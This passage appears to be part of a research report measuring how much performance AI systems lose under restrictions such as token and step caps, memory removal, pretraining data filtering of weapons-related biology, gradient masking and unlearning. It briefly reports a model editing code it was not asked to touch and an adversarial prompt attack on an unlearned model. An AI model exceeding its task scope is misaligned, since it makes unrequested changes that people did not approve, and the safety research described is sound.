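An agent under a fixed token cap can also do more as models improve. With 10 million tokens, GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from August 2024, completed an average of 1.7 of the 32 steps in the larger range. Anthropic's Opus 4.6, from February 2026, completed 9.8. But the cap probably held back more of what the newer model could do, because newer models gain more from larger budgets.

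### Limits on one session and on one agent

ProgramBench measures how much worse an agent does if it stops after one long session. The agent receives a compiled program and its documentation and has to write source code that behaves the same way. Anthropic gave the agent up to five episodes on each of 166 of these tasks. Each episode began with a fresh context of up to a million tokens, and later episodes continued from the code left by the previous one. Opus 5 passed 83% of the hidden tests after one episode and 93% after five.

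A one-episode limit would thus lower the pass rate by 10 points. The share of tests failing would be 17% instead of 7%, which may matter more to someone who needs the program to work. The older Opus 4.8 gained the same 10 points, from 80% to 90%.

The agent lost its context four times in these runs and still made progress, because the code preserved the agent's earlier work. Clearing the context is a mild restriction when the files survive. If the files were also deleted, the agent would have to start from scratch in each episode, and its score after five episodes would presumably be close to its score after one.

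Anthropic ran Opus 5 alone and in teams on BrowseComp, a benchmark of facts that are hard to find on the web. A team of ten agents, each limited to a million tokens, scored 93.6%, which was 3.1 points above the best single-agent result, and finished 5.9 times faster than one agent with a budget of 10 million tokens. On work that is this easy to divide, capping each agent's tokens barely lowers the success rate, but it may not restrict the whole system much either, whereas a cap on the team's total tokens would.

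### Why short tasks hide the cost

Much of the published evidence comes from tasks too short for a horizon limit to have much effect. *UltraHorizon* (Luo, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) compares the length of several agent benchmarks. Tasks averaged 5,700 tokens and eight tool calls in τ-Bench, and 3,500 tokens and nine calls in OdysseyBench. A 30-call limit would not affect most of these tasks, so an experimenter who tested it on them would conclude that it barely reduces performance. In the heaviest setting of the paper's own benchmark, also called UltraHorizon, tasks averaged more than 400 calls.

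The link between task length and tokens is regular enough to make this point more exact. The Decoder reports that, across 211 software tasks from the research institute METR and 78 cyber tasks from AISI, the tokens an agent needs follow a power law in the time a human expert would take. If a task that takes a person h hours needs about c × h^α tokens, a cap of B tokens rules out tasks longer than about

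h = (B/c)^(1/α) hours.

Suppose that α is 1 and an agent uses a million tokens on a task that would take a person one hour. A cap of 5 million tokens then stops the agent from finishing tasks that would take a person more than five hours. On a benchmark of tasks under two hours, neither this cap nor one of 3 million would lower the agent's score, because both affect only longer tasks.

AISI limits agents to 2.5 million tokens when it estimates models' time horizons, the length of task that they can complete reliably. It does this because, without the cap, recent models succeed so often that it can't calculate a horizon. The cap lowers the measured success rates, but the tasks are still too short to show how sharply reliability would fall on longer ones. A looser cap of 20 million tokens might appear to have no effect on these tasks, although recent models would perform much worse under it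 on the cyber ranges.

### When a second attempt looks like a longer horizon

Baek, Liu and Ukpong (2025), in *Emergence*, show how easily chance can be mistaken for the effect of a step limit. Their agents had 30 steps to find each object in simulated rooms. To test whether the limit was holding the agents back, the researchers reran 91 tasks with 60 steps. On these tasks, the success rate of an agent with restricted vision rose from 8.8% to 14.3%, a relative improvement of more than 60% but a difference of only five tasks.

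The agent's successes rose from 8 to 13. It solved seven tasks it had failed before, so it must also have failed two it had previously solved. Only one of the seven new successes took more than 30 steps, the old limit. Baek and colleagues conclude that most of the improvement came from randomness.

The paired calculation leads to the same conclusion. If the longer limit had no effect, each of the nine changed outcomes would be equally likely to go either way, and a split at least as uneven as seven to two would occur about 18% of the time. Only one success needed the extra steps, and it accounts for 1.1 points of the apparent 5.5-point gain.

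The illusion grows if an experimenter reruns only the failures. An agent with a 30% chance of solving any task will fail about 70 tasks out of 100. If it retries those 70 under the same limit, it will solve about 21. An experimenter who had doubled the step limit before the rerun could easily credit the higher limit for those successes. Experimenters can avoid this mistake by rerunning the successes as well and running a second control at the old limit.

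When the agent doesn't know about the limit, the experimenter can instead run each task once at the largest budget and record what the agent had achieved at each point. Anthropic did this with ProgramBench by grading intermediate snapshots of the code, which gave the average score the agent would have had if stopped after any given number of tokens. One set of runs produces the whole curve, so differences between points on it can't come from luck in separate runs. The method fails if the agent would have worked differently had it known its budget was small.

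### Fitting the scaffold to the limit

An agent with 30 steps should work differently from one with 300. It should perhaps plan less, test only the riskiest parts and submit something before time runs out. If a developer imposes the cap without changing the scaffold, the agent may spend all 30 steps exploring and submit nothing. The experiment then measures the cost of a badly prepared agent. Readers usually want to know the difference between the best system the developer could build without the limit and the best one it could build with it:

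cost = max P(scaffold, no limit) − max P(scaffold, limit),

where each maximum is over the scaffolds that the developer could reasonably use.

A poor scaffold can also make a limit look less harmful to performance than it is. Luo and colleagues gave GLM-4.5, an open model from 2025, between 25 and 150 steps to work out the hidden rules of three simulated worlds, with 32 runs at each setting. In a grid world, its score peaked at 7.30 with 125 steps and fell to 6.56 with 150. In a simulated genetics laboratory, it did best with 25 steps. Taken at face value, the second result means that a 25-step cap improved performance.

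Luo and colleagues attribute the decline to a growing pile of observations that the agent did not organise. They then changed the scaffold so that, whenever the history approached the limit of the context window, it cleared the history and prompted the agent to reread its notes. They report that larger step budgets became more useful with this change. The cap had looked harmless because the original scaffold couldn't use the extra steps. Newer models may cope better with long histories, but any scaffold designed for short runs could still hide the effect of a cap.

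On FrontierCode, a benchmark of 150 changes to open-source software, Opus 5 scored highest at medium effort, and its score fell at the highest settings. The model had begun to improve code it hadn't been asked to touch, and the benchmark penalises unrequested edits. When Anthropic added a brief instruction to stay within the scope of the task, the model recovered its performance on most of the affected tasks. Limiting the model's effort therefore appears to improve its work when the prompt lacks that instruction.

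Grading can also bias a comparison between effort levels. In earlier tests of research reports, Anthropic asked models to put tags around the final report. At high effort, models occasionally forgot the tags, and complete reports were scored as if they were empty. Having the model save its report to a file fixed the problem. An experimenter who missed it would have underestimated how much the extra effort improved the reports, and so how much limiting effort would worsen them.

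A fair comparison requires retuning the scaffold as carefully without the cap as with it. A team that spends a month adapting its scaffold to the cap and an afternoon on the uncapped version will underestimate how much the cap reduces performance. Tuning on the test tasks themselves will make a team overestimate how well either version works on other tasks.

### Taking memory away piece by piece

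In robot experiments, Zhang and colleagues showed that removing a memory can have a very narrow effect. They used 16 tasks in which the robot needs information it can no longer see, such as which container hides a cube, how many times it has swung an object or what route a demonstration followed. Their system stores each kind of information separately, so they could remove one kind and leave the rest.

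Removing the robot's record of routes lowered its success rate by 68.0 points on the two tasks that depend on a route and by 3.4 points on the other fourteen. Removing its counter lowered the rate by 62.0 points on the one task that needs that kind of counting and by 1.2 points on the rest. The small losses on other tasks are about the size of the variation between runs, so neither restriction clearly harmed them. Both restrictions were applied at inference time, and the system's weights never changed.

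This pattern is hard to see in the average across all tasks. Removing the routes lowered overall success by about 11.5 points, with only two of the sixteen tasks needing them. If half the tasks had needed routes and the losses had stayed the same, the average would have fallen by about 36 points. The average loss in success from removing memory therefore depends heavily on how many memory-dependent tasks the benchmark includes.

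Another of their tests kept the whole memory and changed only how the agent decided when to read it. The original system uses fixed rules that look up a record only when the next action depends on it. When a language model made that decision instead, success fell from 67.4% to 55.5%. The drop was 17.2 percentage points on the ten tasks with notes to retrieve and 3.0 on the other six. On three tasks where the fixed rules never looked up an object's record, the model did so roughly 30 to 40 times per episode. In one of these tasks, a remembered position sometimes replaced what the camera currently showed, and success fell by 38 points.

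Timing mattered for software agents too. *Remember When It Matters* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested a second agent that watches the first one work, keeps notes and occasionally reminds it of something, such as a requirement it is about to break. With this help, the score of Anthropic's Sonnet 4.5 rose from 37.6% to 45.9% on Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks, and from 55.0% to 61.8% on customer-service tasks. Occasional reminders worked better than showing the agent its notes all the time.

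Opus 4.6, a stronger model, kept the notes for Sonnet 4.5, so the 8.3 points Sonnet gained on command-line tasks can't be attributed to memory alone. When Opus 4.6 did the tasks itself with the same kind of help, it gained only 2.4 points on the command-line tasks and 2.5 on the others. Sonnet's larger gain may have come partly from Opus's judgement, though Sonnet may also lose track of its work more often.

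### When removing memory helps

Pham and colleagues found that removing an agent's lessons can improve its performance, and other kinds of memory from earlier tasks can also do more harm than good. In *AdMem*, Wang, Lu and colleagues (2026) gave agents a series of 707 tasks in eight domains, from household chores to online shopping. All the agents used Claude Haiku 4.5, a small Anthropic model. One started every task afresh and solved 388. Another used Agent Workflow Memory, an existing method that turns past successes into reusable procedures. It solved 312 and did worse than the agent without memory in seven of the eight domains.

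Wang and colleagues give two reasons. The method treats a procedure that worked by luck as being as reliable as one that works in general, and it never removes a bad one, so a single wrong lesson can harm performance on many later tasks. It did help in the remaining domain, a set of formal planning puzzles that share the same actions. The researchers ran each version only once, but they cite a separate benchmark in which the same method scored lower than an agent without memory on multi-turn tasks with three of four models.

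Wang and colleagues' AdMem system makes the agent state what it expects from each action. A second model then checks the outcome and records whether the action worked. Unhelpful entries lose rank and eventually disappear. AdMem solved 441 tasks.

Full records of past successes can be even worse than summaries of them. In *When Successful Memories Mislead Embodied Agents*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave agents complete transcripts of similar tasks from a pool of 252 successes. On 134 simulated household tasks, the success rate of gpt-5.4-mini, a small OpenAI model, fell from 78.4% to 59.7%. With the transcripts, it failed 38 tasks that it had solved without them and solved 13 that it had failed.

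Length explains only part of the harm. In tests with two sizes of Qwen2.5, an open model, shortening the transcripts from about 15,000 tokens to 2,000 recovered 3 of the 52 points the smaller model had lost and 11 of the larger model's 18. The transcripts also came from an older version of the test environment, and the agents copied commands that differed in the newer one. Correcting 19 of 877 lines raised the smaller model's success rate from 20.1% to 82.1%, higher than with no memory. Li and colleagues didn't repeat this correction with gpt-5.4-mini, so the cause of its losses is less certain.

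The table shows how much the success rate drops when each kind of memory is removed. The drops are calculated from task counts, so some differ by 0.1 from the difference between the rounded success rates.

| Memory removed | Success with it | Success without it | Cost of removal (points) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Agent Workflow Memory (Wang and colleagues) | 44.1% | 54.9% | −10.7 |
| AdMem, including its planning tools (Wang and colleagues) | 62.4% | 54.9% | +7.5 |
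| Old transcripts, gpt-5.4-mini (Li and colleagues) | 59.7% | 78.4% | −18.7 |
| Old transcripts, smaller Qwen (Li and colleagues) | 20.1% | 72.4% | −52.2 |
| Old transcripts, larger Qwen (Li and colleagues) | 69.4% | 87.3% | −17.9 |
| Corrected transcripts, smaller Qwen (Li and colleagues) | 82.1% | 72.4% | +9.7 |
| Fresh transcripts, smaller Qwen (Li and colleagues) | 79.9% | 72.4% | +7.5 |
| Transcripts of science tasks, smaller Qwen (Li and colleagues) | 38.3% | 25.5% | +12.8 |

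Each negative figure compares no memory with one badly suited memory, which a sensible developer would repair or switch off anyway. A lasting ban takes away the benefit of the best memory the developer could otherwise have used. On the 707 tasks, that benefit is at most 7.5 points for the systems tested, because AdMem also has planning tools that the memoryless agent lacked, and these may explain some of its lead.

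Wang and colleagues tested planning tools and long-term memory separately on 20 text adventure games. The agent solved 8 games with neither, and also 8 with only the planning tools. With both, it solved 9 on its first pass through the games and 12 on its third, as its stored memory grew. Removing the memory from that agent therefore lost it one game on the first pass and four by the third. With only the memory, it solved 4 games on its first pass, so removing the memory would have let it solve four more. Twenty games are too few to be certain of any of these differences, and by the third pass the agent was replaying games it had already seen, which few real jobs allow.

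## Pretraining experiments that leave a subject out of the data

Measuring the drawbacks of leaving a subject out of the pretraining data requires training two matched models, one on filtered data and one on all the data. Several research groups have done this at small scale since 2025. They measure success on a forget set, which covers material they want the model to know less well, and side effects on a retain set, which covers material they want it to keep knowing.

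### How data filtering works

Researchers can't read hundreds of millions of documents, so they label a sample and train a classifier to score the rest. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tried to leave out biology related to biological weapons. They started with scientific papers that the makers of an existing benchmark had set aside as risky, and used a language model to pick out 6,178 technical terms typical of those papers. They kept documents containing fewer than two of these terms, about 92% of the main corpus, without further checks. They used a small classifier, trained on about 198,000 examples, to check the others.

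A classifier that does well on test documents may still make a poor filter. *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering* (Chen, Tucker and colleagues at Anthropic, 2025) compares six ways of spotting text about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Prompting a large model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, worked best on synthetic documents. But when a prompted classifier checked a smaller one's choices, the model trained on the filtered data did slightly better on weapons questions than the model trained on unfiltered data. Chen and colleagues suspect this happened because real documents differ too much from the synthetic ones.

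The next step is to choose a threshold. The classifier gives each document a score between 0 and 1, and the developer removes everything that scores above the threshold. Lowering it catches more of the dangerous text but also throws away more harmless text. Suppose that the score p is the true probability that a document is dangerous, that missing a dangerous document does harm h, and that losing a harmless one wastes value v. Removing the document is then worthwhile when p × h is greater than (1 − p) × v, which means when

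p > v / (v + h).

O'Brien and colleagues used a threshold of 0.0105, which would be right if missing a dangerous document were about 94 times as bad as losing a harmless one, while Chen and colleagues used 0.939, which would be right if losing a harmless document were about 15 times as bad as missing a dangerous one. Neither group derived its threshold this way, and classifiers' scores are rarely true probabilities, so the thresholds don't show that one group was more cautious than the other.

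The amounts of text removed are easier to compare within one study than across studies. In the last phase of training, O'Brien and colleagues' classifier removed 2.0% of documents at a threshold of 0.5 and 5.0% at 0.0105. Removing every document with two listed terms, without using the classifier, took out 9.4%. On a test set, the list caught 98% of the risky documents, but only 44% of the documents it flagged were risky. More than a third of the test set was risky, so the share of flagged documents that are risky would presumably be lower in ordinary web text.

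The developer can remove whole documents or only parts of them. Rathi and Radford, who filtered out medicine, found that only about 23% of the documents in their corpus had no medical tokens. In the documents their document classifier flagged, half the tokens weren't medical. Document filtering therefore removes a lot of harmless text and still leaves some medical text in the documents it keeps. Their token filter either lets the model read the flagged tokens without training it to predict them or replaces them with a placeholder. In tests that filtered between 3% and 50% of all tokens, token filtering reduced the model's ability in biology less than document filtering did for the same reduction in medical ability.

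Finally, the researchers train both models for the same length of time and test them. To keep the amount of training equal, O'Brien and colleagues trained the filtered models twice on a little of the remaining text, and Chen and colleagues drew replacement documents from a larger pool. These experiments therefore measure the effect of replacing text on one subject with more text on others. A developer who had already run out of good text might lose more from filtering.

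Changing the filter's threshold during training also changes the experiment. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) notes that developers may discover poor filtering only at the end of a long run, and may have to train again from scratch to fix it. If they use a safety classifier at run time instead, they can change its threshold after the model is finished.

### Removing risky biology from a 6.9-billion-parameter model

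O'Brien and colleagues trained models of 6.9 billion parameters on 550 billion tokens each. The first 500 billion came from the web, and the last 50 billion had much more science and more examples of following instructions. They mainly wanted to build a model that outsiders couldn't easily retrain to recover the missing knowledge, but the experiment also measures side effects, because the models differ only in their data.

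In this case, building and running the filter added at most 0.83% to the computation of a training run, although the *International AI Safety Report 2026* lists high cost among the difficulties of filtering. The share should be smaller for larger models, because the computation for classifying grows with the amount of text, while the computation for training grows with the amount of text multiplied by the size of the model. Measuring the filter's effect took far more computation than filtering did, because it required a second full run. Each run used 128 high-end chips for about five days, and the project's computing contract for pretraining was $476,000.

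The table shows accuracy in percent. "List" means removing every document with two or more listed terms, and "classifier" means running the classifier on those documents first. The general average covers four tests: MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects; LAMBADA, in which the model predicts the last word of a passage; and two tests of common sense.

| Filter in main phase | Filter in last phase | Risky biology, multiple choice | Risky biology, answers scored separately | MMLU | LAMBADA | General average |
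| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | None | 43.0 | 36.3 | 44.9 | 47.1 | 56.1 |
| List | List | 35.4 | 24.4 | 43.2 | 47.3 | 55.5 |
| List | Classifier | 34.0 | 26.8 | 44.8 | 54.1 | 57.9 |
| Classifier | Classifier | 35.3 | 25.7 | 43.9 | 51.8 | 57.4 |
| Classifier | List | 36.8 | 25.2 | 43.2 | 48.9 | 56.2 |

Guessing would score 25% on both biology tests. All the filters brought the model close to 25% when it had to judge each answer without seeing the others. On ordinary multiple choice, the filtered models kept between half and two-thirds of their above-chance score. Some of that remaining score may reflect test-taking skill. In the original benchmark, always picking the longest answer scores 46%, and three other models correctly answered 405 of the questions from the options alone. O'Brien and colleagues dropped those questions from the multiple-choice test, but subtler hints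 may remain.

They report no observed loss of unrelated abilities, which is a fair description of the averages, but individual results vary more. Both models that used the bare list of terms in the last, science-rich phase of training scored about 1.7 points lower on MMLU than the unfiltered model, while the two that used the classifier in that phase scored 0.1 and 1.0 points lower. Biology alone probably doesn't explain the larger drop, since only four of MMLU's 57 subjects are biological, and a ten-point fall in all four would lower the total by less than a point. The pattern is consistent with a crude filter also removing useful science. However, a different random seed might produce differences this large, and each kind of model was trained only once.

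The apparent improvement in the third row is probably not real either. Nearly all of the 1.8-point rise in the average comes from LAMBADA, and leaving out virology is unlikely to make a model better at finishing passages. The LAMBADA score also seems to change easily for other reasons. Elsewhere in the paper, the unfiltered model scores 51.9% on it instead of 47.1%, and a short round of extra training on multiple-choice questions raised two models' scores by 8 to 10 points. On the other three tests, the third-row model gained 0.1 points on average and the second-row model lost 0.8.

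EleutherAI, the research group that led the work, writes in a shorter account, *Deep Ignorance*, that its researchers were surprised how little harm came from removing around a tenth of the data. They concluded that filtering too little is a more common problem than filtering too much. The results rule out a collapse in general ability, but not a loss of about a point.

When the prompt included the summary of a relevant paper, the filtered models answered questions about risky biology nearly as well as the unfiltered model. The filter had removed facts but left most of the ability to read and use them. This should reassure a developer worried about side effects, but not one who wanted the model to be unable to help with risky biology.

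### What a drop from 33.7% to 30.8% means

Chen and colleagues' headline result is that filtering reduced a model's performance on weapons questions by 33%. The model's accuracy fell from 33.7% to 30.8%, which is only 2.9 percentage points. The questions had four options, and the paper confirms that it uses 25% as the score for guessing. The filtered model therefore kept

(30.8 − 25) / (33.7 − 25) = 5.8 / 8.7 ≈ 0.67

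of the unfiltered model's above-chance performance and lost the other third.

If a model knows a share k of the answers and guesses the rest, its accuracy is k + (1 − k)/4. On that assumption, the unfiltered model knew 11.6% of the answers and the filtered one 7.7%, so the filter removed a third of the little the model knew. Chen and colleagues describe the models only as medium-sized, and a larger model would have had more knowledge to lose.

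Each accuracy has a margin of ±0.4 points. If those margins are standard errors, the 95% interval for the reduction runs from about 22% to 44%, so the effect is real but its size is uncertain. Chen and colleagues present this threshold as one point on a curve of possible trade-offs. If they picked it after seeing the scores, a repeat would probably give a slightly less favourable result.

At that threshold, Chen and colleagues found no significant drop in performance on prose, code, mathematics, MMLU as a whole, or MMLU's chemistry and biology questions. When they filtered more aggressively, chemistry and biology scores fell the most. Mathematics scores rose at some thresholds and fell at others, which they attributed to noise.

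A test with the same margins would have an 80% chance of detecting a loss of about 1.6 points. For a model that scores 8.7 points above chance, that is nearly a fifth of its advantage over guessing. A study could therefore report "no significant drop" despite quite a large relative loss on any subject in which the models were already weak.

### Reading compute slowdown from a loss curve

Researchers can avoid some of these problems by measuring loss, which is how badly a model predicts text. Loss is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to each actual next token, averaged over many tokens, so lower is better. It changes smoothly even in models too small to answer exam questions, but a difference of 0.1 means little to most people. Compute slowdown expresses such a difference in terms of training effort.

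Rathi and Radford trained models of 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters, both with and without filtering. When they plotted the unfiltered models' loss on medical text against training compute, with both axes logarithmic, the points lay close to a straight line. In symbols, L = a × C^(−α), where L is the loss, C is the compute, and a and α are constants read from the line. If a filtered model trained with compute C_f has a medical loss of L_f, an unfiltered model would have reached the same loss with compute

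C_b = (a / L_f)^(1/α),

and the slowdown is C_f / C_b.

Document filtering slowed learning in the largest models by a factor of around 30, and replacing medical tokens with a placeholder slowed it by a factor of more than 7,000. Both kinds of filtering had a larger effect as the models grew, because the unfiltered models kept learning medicine faster than the filtered ones.

Because compute grows with the square of the model's size, a slowdown of 30 means that the 1.8-billion-parameter model predicted medical text about as well as an unfiltered model with 330 million parameters. A slowdown of 7,000 corresponds to an unfiltered model with about 22 million. The paper describes its series as starting at 61 million, so the 7,000 figure appears to be an extrapolation below the smallest model, and "thousands" is probably a safer reading.

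The loss of knowledge was obvious in conversation. When Rathi and Radford asked the model trained with medical tokens removed from its data how to tell a cold from Covid, it answered that a cold is a lack of heat, usually below 10 °C.

Biology was the subject closest to medicine that Rathi and Radford meant to keep, and the token-filtered models scored slightly lower than the unfiltered one on MMLU's biology questions. Filtering showed no effect on other scientific subjects or the humanities. The boundary of medicine was partly a choice, since they included human physiology and virology but not public health or psychology. A developer who drew it elsewhere would lose different knowledge. When Rathi and Radford set the threshold to remove more tokens, performance fell in all subjects.

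Loss falls slowly as compute increases, so by the same arithmetic a small rise in loss corresponds to a large slowdown. Suppose that α is 0.05, a value chosen only for illustration. A slowdown of 7,000 then corresponds to a loss about 56% higher, and a slowdown of 30 to one about 19% higher. A rise of just 1% in the loss on a retained subject would mean a slowdown of 1.22, or 22% more compute for the same result. Few multiple-choice tests could detect a 1% change in loss, but needing 22% more compute would matter to a developer spending hundreds of millions of dollars on training.

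### Confining a subject to parameters that can be deleted

Filtering removes only the text that the classifier finds. In *Beyond Data Filtering*, Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025) instead trained a model on all the text while steering what it learned about one subject into a small part of the network, then deleted that part. They call the method selective gradient masking. A gradient is the set of adjustments to a model's parameters that would reduce its error on a piece of text.

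In an experiment with biology, they reserved one of the 32 attention heads in each layer (the parts that carry information between tokens) and 64 of the layer's 4,096 hidden units. Training then depended on the label of the text:

- For text labelled as biology, the whole network made the prediction, but training changed only the reserved parameters.
- For a tenth of the other text, training switched the reserved parameters off, so that the rest of the network learned to manage without them.
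- For everything else, training proceeded as usual.

At the end, the researchers set the reserved parameters to zero.

The method still works when some labels are wrong. Once the reserved parameters specialise in a subject, they also take up most of the learning from unlabelled text about it. Shilov and colleagues tested this by trying to keep Spanish out of a model trained on children's stories in English and Spanish. They left 144 million Spanish tokens unlabelled. After they deleted the reserved parameters, the model predicted Spanish about as well as an ordinary model trained on 965,000 Spanish tokens, less than 1% as many.

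The biology experiments used models of 254 million parameters trained on English Wikipedia and compared the method with two filters. The weak filter removed articles about biology. The strict one also removed articles about medicine, chemistry, and the earth and environment. Each result is given as a compute penalty, which is the percentage less training compute an ordinary model would need to perform as well as the restricted one. A 50% penalty is a twofold slowdown, and a 99% penalty is a 100-fold slowdown.

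| Subject tested | Weak filter | Strict filter | Selective gradient masking |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Biology | 95% | 96% | 99% |
| Medicine, chemistry, earth and environment | 7% | 67% | 38% |
| Culture, geography, history and society | −10% | −15% | 5% |

Selective gradient masking removed the most biology knowledge, and was the only method that made the model worse at general subjects, by 5% or 6% (the paper gives both figures). The filtered models improved at general subjects because they were trained on other text in place of the biology. The improvement seems a little too large, though. Biology made up 3.7% of the tokens, so removing it left room for only about 4% more of other text. Some of the weak filter's 10% gain may come from error in the fitted curves, which are based on four models.

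A single training run isn't enough to measure the method's full effect, because the model differs from an ordinary one even before the reserved parameters are deleted. In the main biology experiment, it already had an 85% penalty on biology before deletion, because so few of its parameters could learthe subject. Comparing the model before and after deletion would miss most of the effect. With looser settings, the penalty was 30% before deletion and 88% after.

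*Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues, 2026) developed the idea into a network with a separate removable module for each of several subjects. A developer could serve the same model with its virology module to a vetted laboratory and without it to everyone else. Choosing which modules to run restricts the model at inference time, but this works only because the developer trained the model in modules, and that training has a drawback even when every module is on.

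In Roland and colleagues' tests, the modular model lost little performance on the core topics. On synthetic children's stories, it matched an ordinary model that had completed 94% of its training, compared with 96% for models trained on filtered data, averaged over three runs. One modular run replaced five filtered ones, which cut the training cost to a fifth. They also trained models of 50 million to 5 billion parameters. As the models grew, the gap between filtered and unfiltered ones widened on the removed subjects but stayed small on the retained ones, so spillover from filtering did not get noticeably worse over that range.

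### How far the damage spreads

Spillover is clearest in subjects close to the missing one. Even the weak Wikipedia filter, which removed only articles about biology, led to a 7% penalty in medicine, chemistry and environmental science. Shilov and colleagues expected this, since biology helps a model learn those subjects. The strict filter also removed articles on the neighbouring subjects, so much of its 67% penalty comes from drawing the boundary too widely rather than from skills depending on one another. A better classifier could reduce the penalty from overly broad filtering, but not the penalty that arises because subjects such as medicine depend on biology.

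Methods that act on the weights during training seem to interfere with more of a model's other abilities than data filtering does. Selective gradient masking had a 38% penalty in the neighbouring subjects, although the model was trained on every article about them. *DETER* (2026) studies a more forceful method, which pushes a model away from medical text during pretraining instead of omitting the text. It suggests that in small models this may disrupt features that many tasks share. Data filtering leaves a gap in what the model learns but doesn't push against anything it has learned, which may be why its effects are more confined to the omitted subject.

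None of the filtering studies found a clear drop in performance in distant subjects, but their ability to detect one depended on how they measured it. With the illustrative α of 0.05, the weak filter's 7% penalty corresponds to a rise in loss of less than 0.4%. Shilov and colleagues could detect an effect that small because they measured loss on thousands of articles and averaged three runs. Noise would almost certainly have hidden it on a multiple-choice exam given to one pair of small models. The exam results that showed no drop are therefore compatible with the 7% penalty.

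There is still some positive evidence that filtering spares distant subjects, because general-knowledge scores on Wikipedia improved on the same sensitive measure. A filter that removes a few percent of the text and replaces it with other good text probably does almost no harm to unrelated knowledge and may improve it.

Knowledge tests can miss other side effects of filtering. Rathi and Radford later trained their models to refuse medical questions and answer ordinary ones. The document-filtered model learned the distinction badly and refused harmless requests almost as often as medical ones. The model trained with medical tokens removed refused medical questions twice as often as the unfiltered model, with no notable rise in other refusals. Neither filter was meant to change how well the models learned to refuse, and exam scores on the retained subjects did not predict the difference.

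O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that removing so much text may change a model in ways standard benchmarks don't cover. They did not separately train their models as assistants or test them as agents, so *Deep Ignorance* has no evidence on whether filtering affects long tasks, tool use or work from notes. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* still lists as an open question whether filtering one domain can substantially harm abilities in another.

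### Leaving out a skill

A filter for memory, planning or self-knowledge would have to recognise text that teaches a skill without naming it. Rathi and Radford point out that even their classifier finds text related to medical knowledge, which isn't always the text that most improves medical ability.

In *General progress substitutes for specific training data in language models*, Marosi and Antal (2026) withheld skills as well as facts. In one experiment, they trained models on records of chess games but did not train them to predict any move by a player in check, when the rules require the player to protect the king. Those moves still appeared in the models' input.

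A model with 64 million parameters learned only part of the rule. When in check, it put 48% of its probability on illegal moves that would have been legal without the check, compared with 2% for a fully trained model. But it was nearly as good at choosing among the legal replies. The legal reply it rated most likely matched the move actually played 64% of the time, against 68% for the fully trained model and 30% for chance. Models trained only on games without checks did almost as well at this, because they had learned from the rest of chess what a good move looks like.

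Marosi and Antal conclude that filtering delays a capability, and that progress on the remaining data partly makes up for what is missing. They found similar delays in models of up to 7 billion parameters trained on web text. The missing rule also became easier to teach later as the models improved, so such a restriction may not last as long in more capable models.

The more general a skill is, the more of the text left after filtering will teach it. A developer could remove every chess game with a check in it, but removing every text in which someone makes a plan, hits a problem and changes course would take out most novels, histories and bug reports. Light filtering would leave such a general skill largely intact, while filtering heavily enough to remove it would weaken the model across the board.

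Cybersecurity lies somewhere in between, since attackers and defenders need much of the same knowledge. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* treats it as unresolved whether filtering can limit abilities so closely tied to useful ones. Roland and colleagues included cybersecurity among their removable subjects, but their data were research papers, and they measured how well the model predicted such papers. A model could get much worse at that and still be good at finding bugs, because it would have learned programming from the ordinary code that stayed in the training data.

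These results also may not hold for larger models. The largest models in these experiments had about 7 billion parameters, and Rathi and Radford's finding that filtering works better as models grow extends only to 1.8 billion. They warn that this trend could reverse if much larger models learn a subject from the few examples that the filter misses. A developer would then have to lower the threshold for removing text to get the same effect, and would lose more harmless text.

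## Removing a capability after pretraining

A developer can also try to remove a skill that a model has already learned, which researchers call unlearning. This takes far less compute than a new pretraining run, since the best-known method needs only a few hundred updates to the weights. It can also target dangers that nobody foresaw when pretraining began. The unmodified model can serve as the control, so the developer doesn't need a matched training run.

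The drawback is spillover into skills that share the same internal representations. *RippleBench* (Rinberg, Shilov and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes two sources. Some spillover is unavoidable because a model can rebuild a removed capability from harmless fragments of knowledge, so removing it completely would mean removing those fragments too. The rest is incidental, and it is the only part a better method can reduce. If two subjects often appear together in the training text, a method meant to remove one may suppress both, even though neither depends on the other.

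### How representation misdirection works

The usual baseline in this field is representation misdirection for unlearning (RMU). *The WMDP Benchmark* (2024) introduced it along with 3,668 multiple-choice questions on knowledge that could help someone build biological, chemical or cyber weapons. O'Brien and colleagues took their test of risky biology from those questions.

RMU needs a forget set and a retain set. For biology, the forget set was a collection of research papers behind the benchmark's questions, and the retain set was general text from Wikipedia. The developer keeps a frozen copy of the original model and chooses one layer, usually an early one. Call the activations at that layer h(x) in the model under training and h₀(x) in the frozen copy, where x is a piece of text. Training then minimises

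L = average of ‖h(x) − c·u‖² over the forget set + α × average of ‖h(x) − h₀(x)‖² over the retain set.

In the first term, u is a random direction and c sets how far along it the activations should go. This term pushes the activations for dangerous text towards a meaningless point, so the later layers receive noise instead of information. The second term keeps the activations for ordinary text near their original values. The weight α sets how much the second term counts relative to the first. Training changes only the chosen layer and the two before it.

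An earlier, more intuitive version of RMU pushed the activations in the direction that separates the prompt "You are a novice at [subject]" from "You are an expert at [subject]". The researchers later found that the effect came from making the activations larger, whatever their direction, and switched to a random direction. RMU therefore doesn't make an expert model answer like a novice. When the researchers attacked one of the treated models with optimised prompts about influenza, it produced gibberish.

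A made-up example shows the effect and limits of α. Suppose the activations for forget-set text start 10 units from their random target, and training moves them a fraction s of the way. Because the weights are shared, activations for general text move 1% as far, and those for text on a neighbouring subject move half as far. The neighbouring subject isn't in the retain set, so its movement isn't counted in the loss. The loss is then 100(1 − s)² + α × 100 × 0.01² × s², which is smallest when s = 1/(1 + 0.0001α).

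| α (illustrative) | Forget-set text moves | General text moves | Neighbouring text moves |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 120 | 9.9 | 0.10 | 4.9 |
| 1,200 | 8.9 | 0.09 | 4.5 |
| 12,000 | 4.5 | 0.05 | 2.3 |

General text hardly moves at any setting, so a broad exam would show little damage. The neighbouring subject always moves half as far as the target, so raising α protects it only by weakening the removal. Adding the neighbouring subject to the retain set at α = 1,200 would reduce s to about 0.003, so the model would forget almost nothing.

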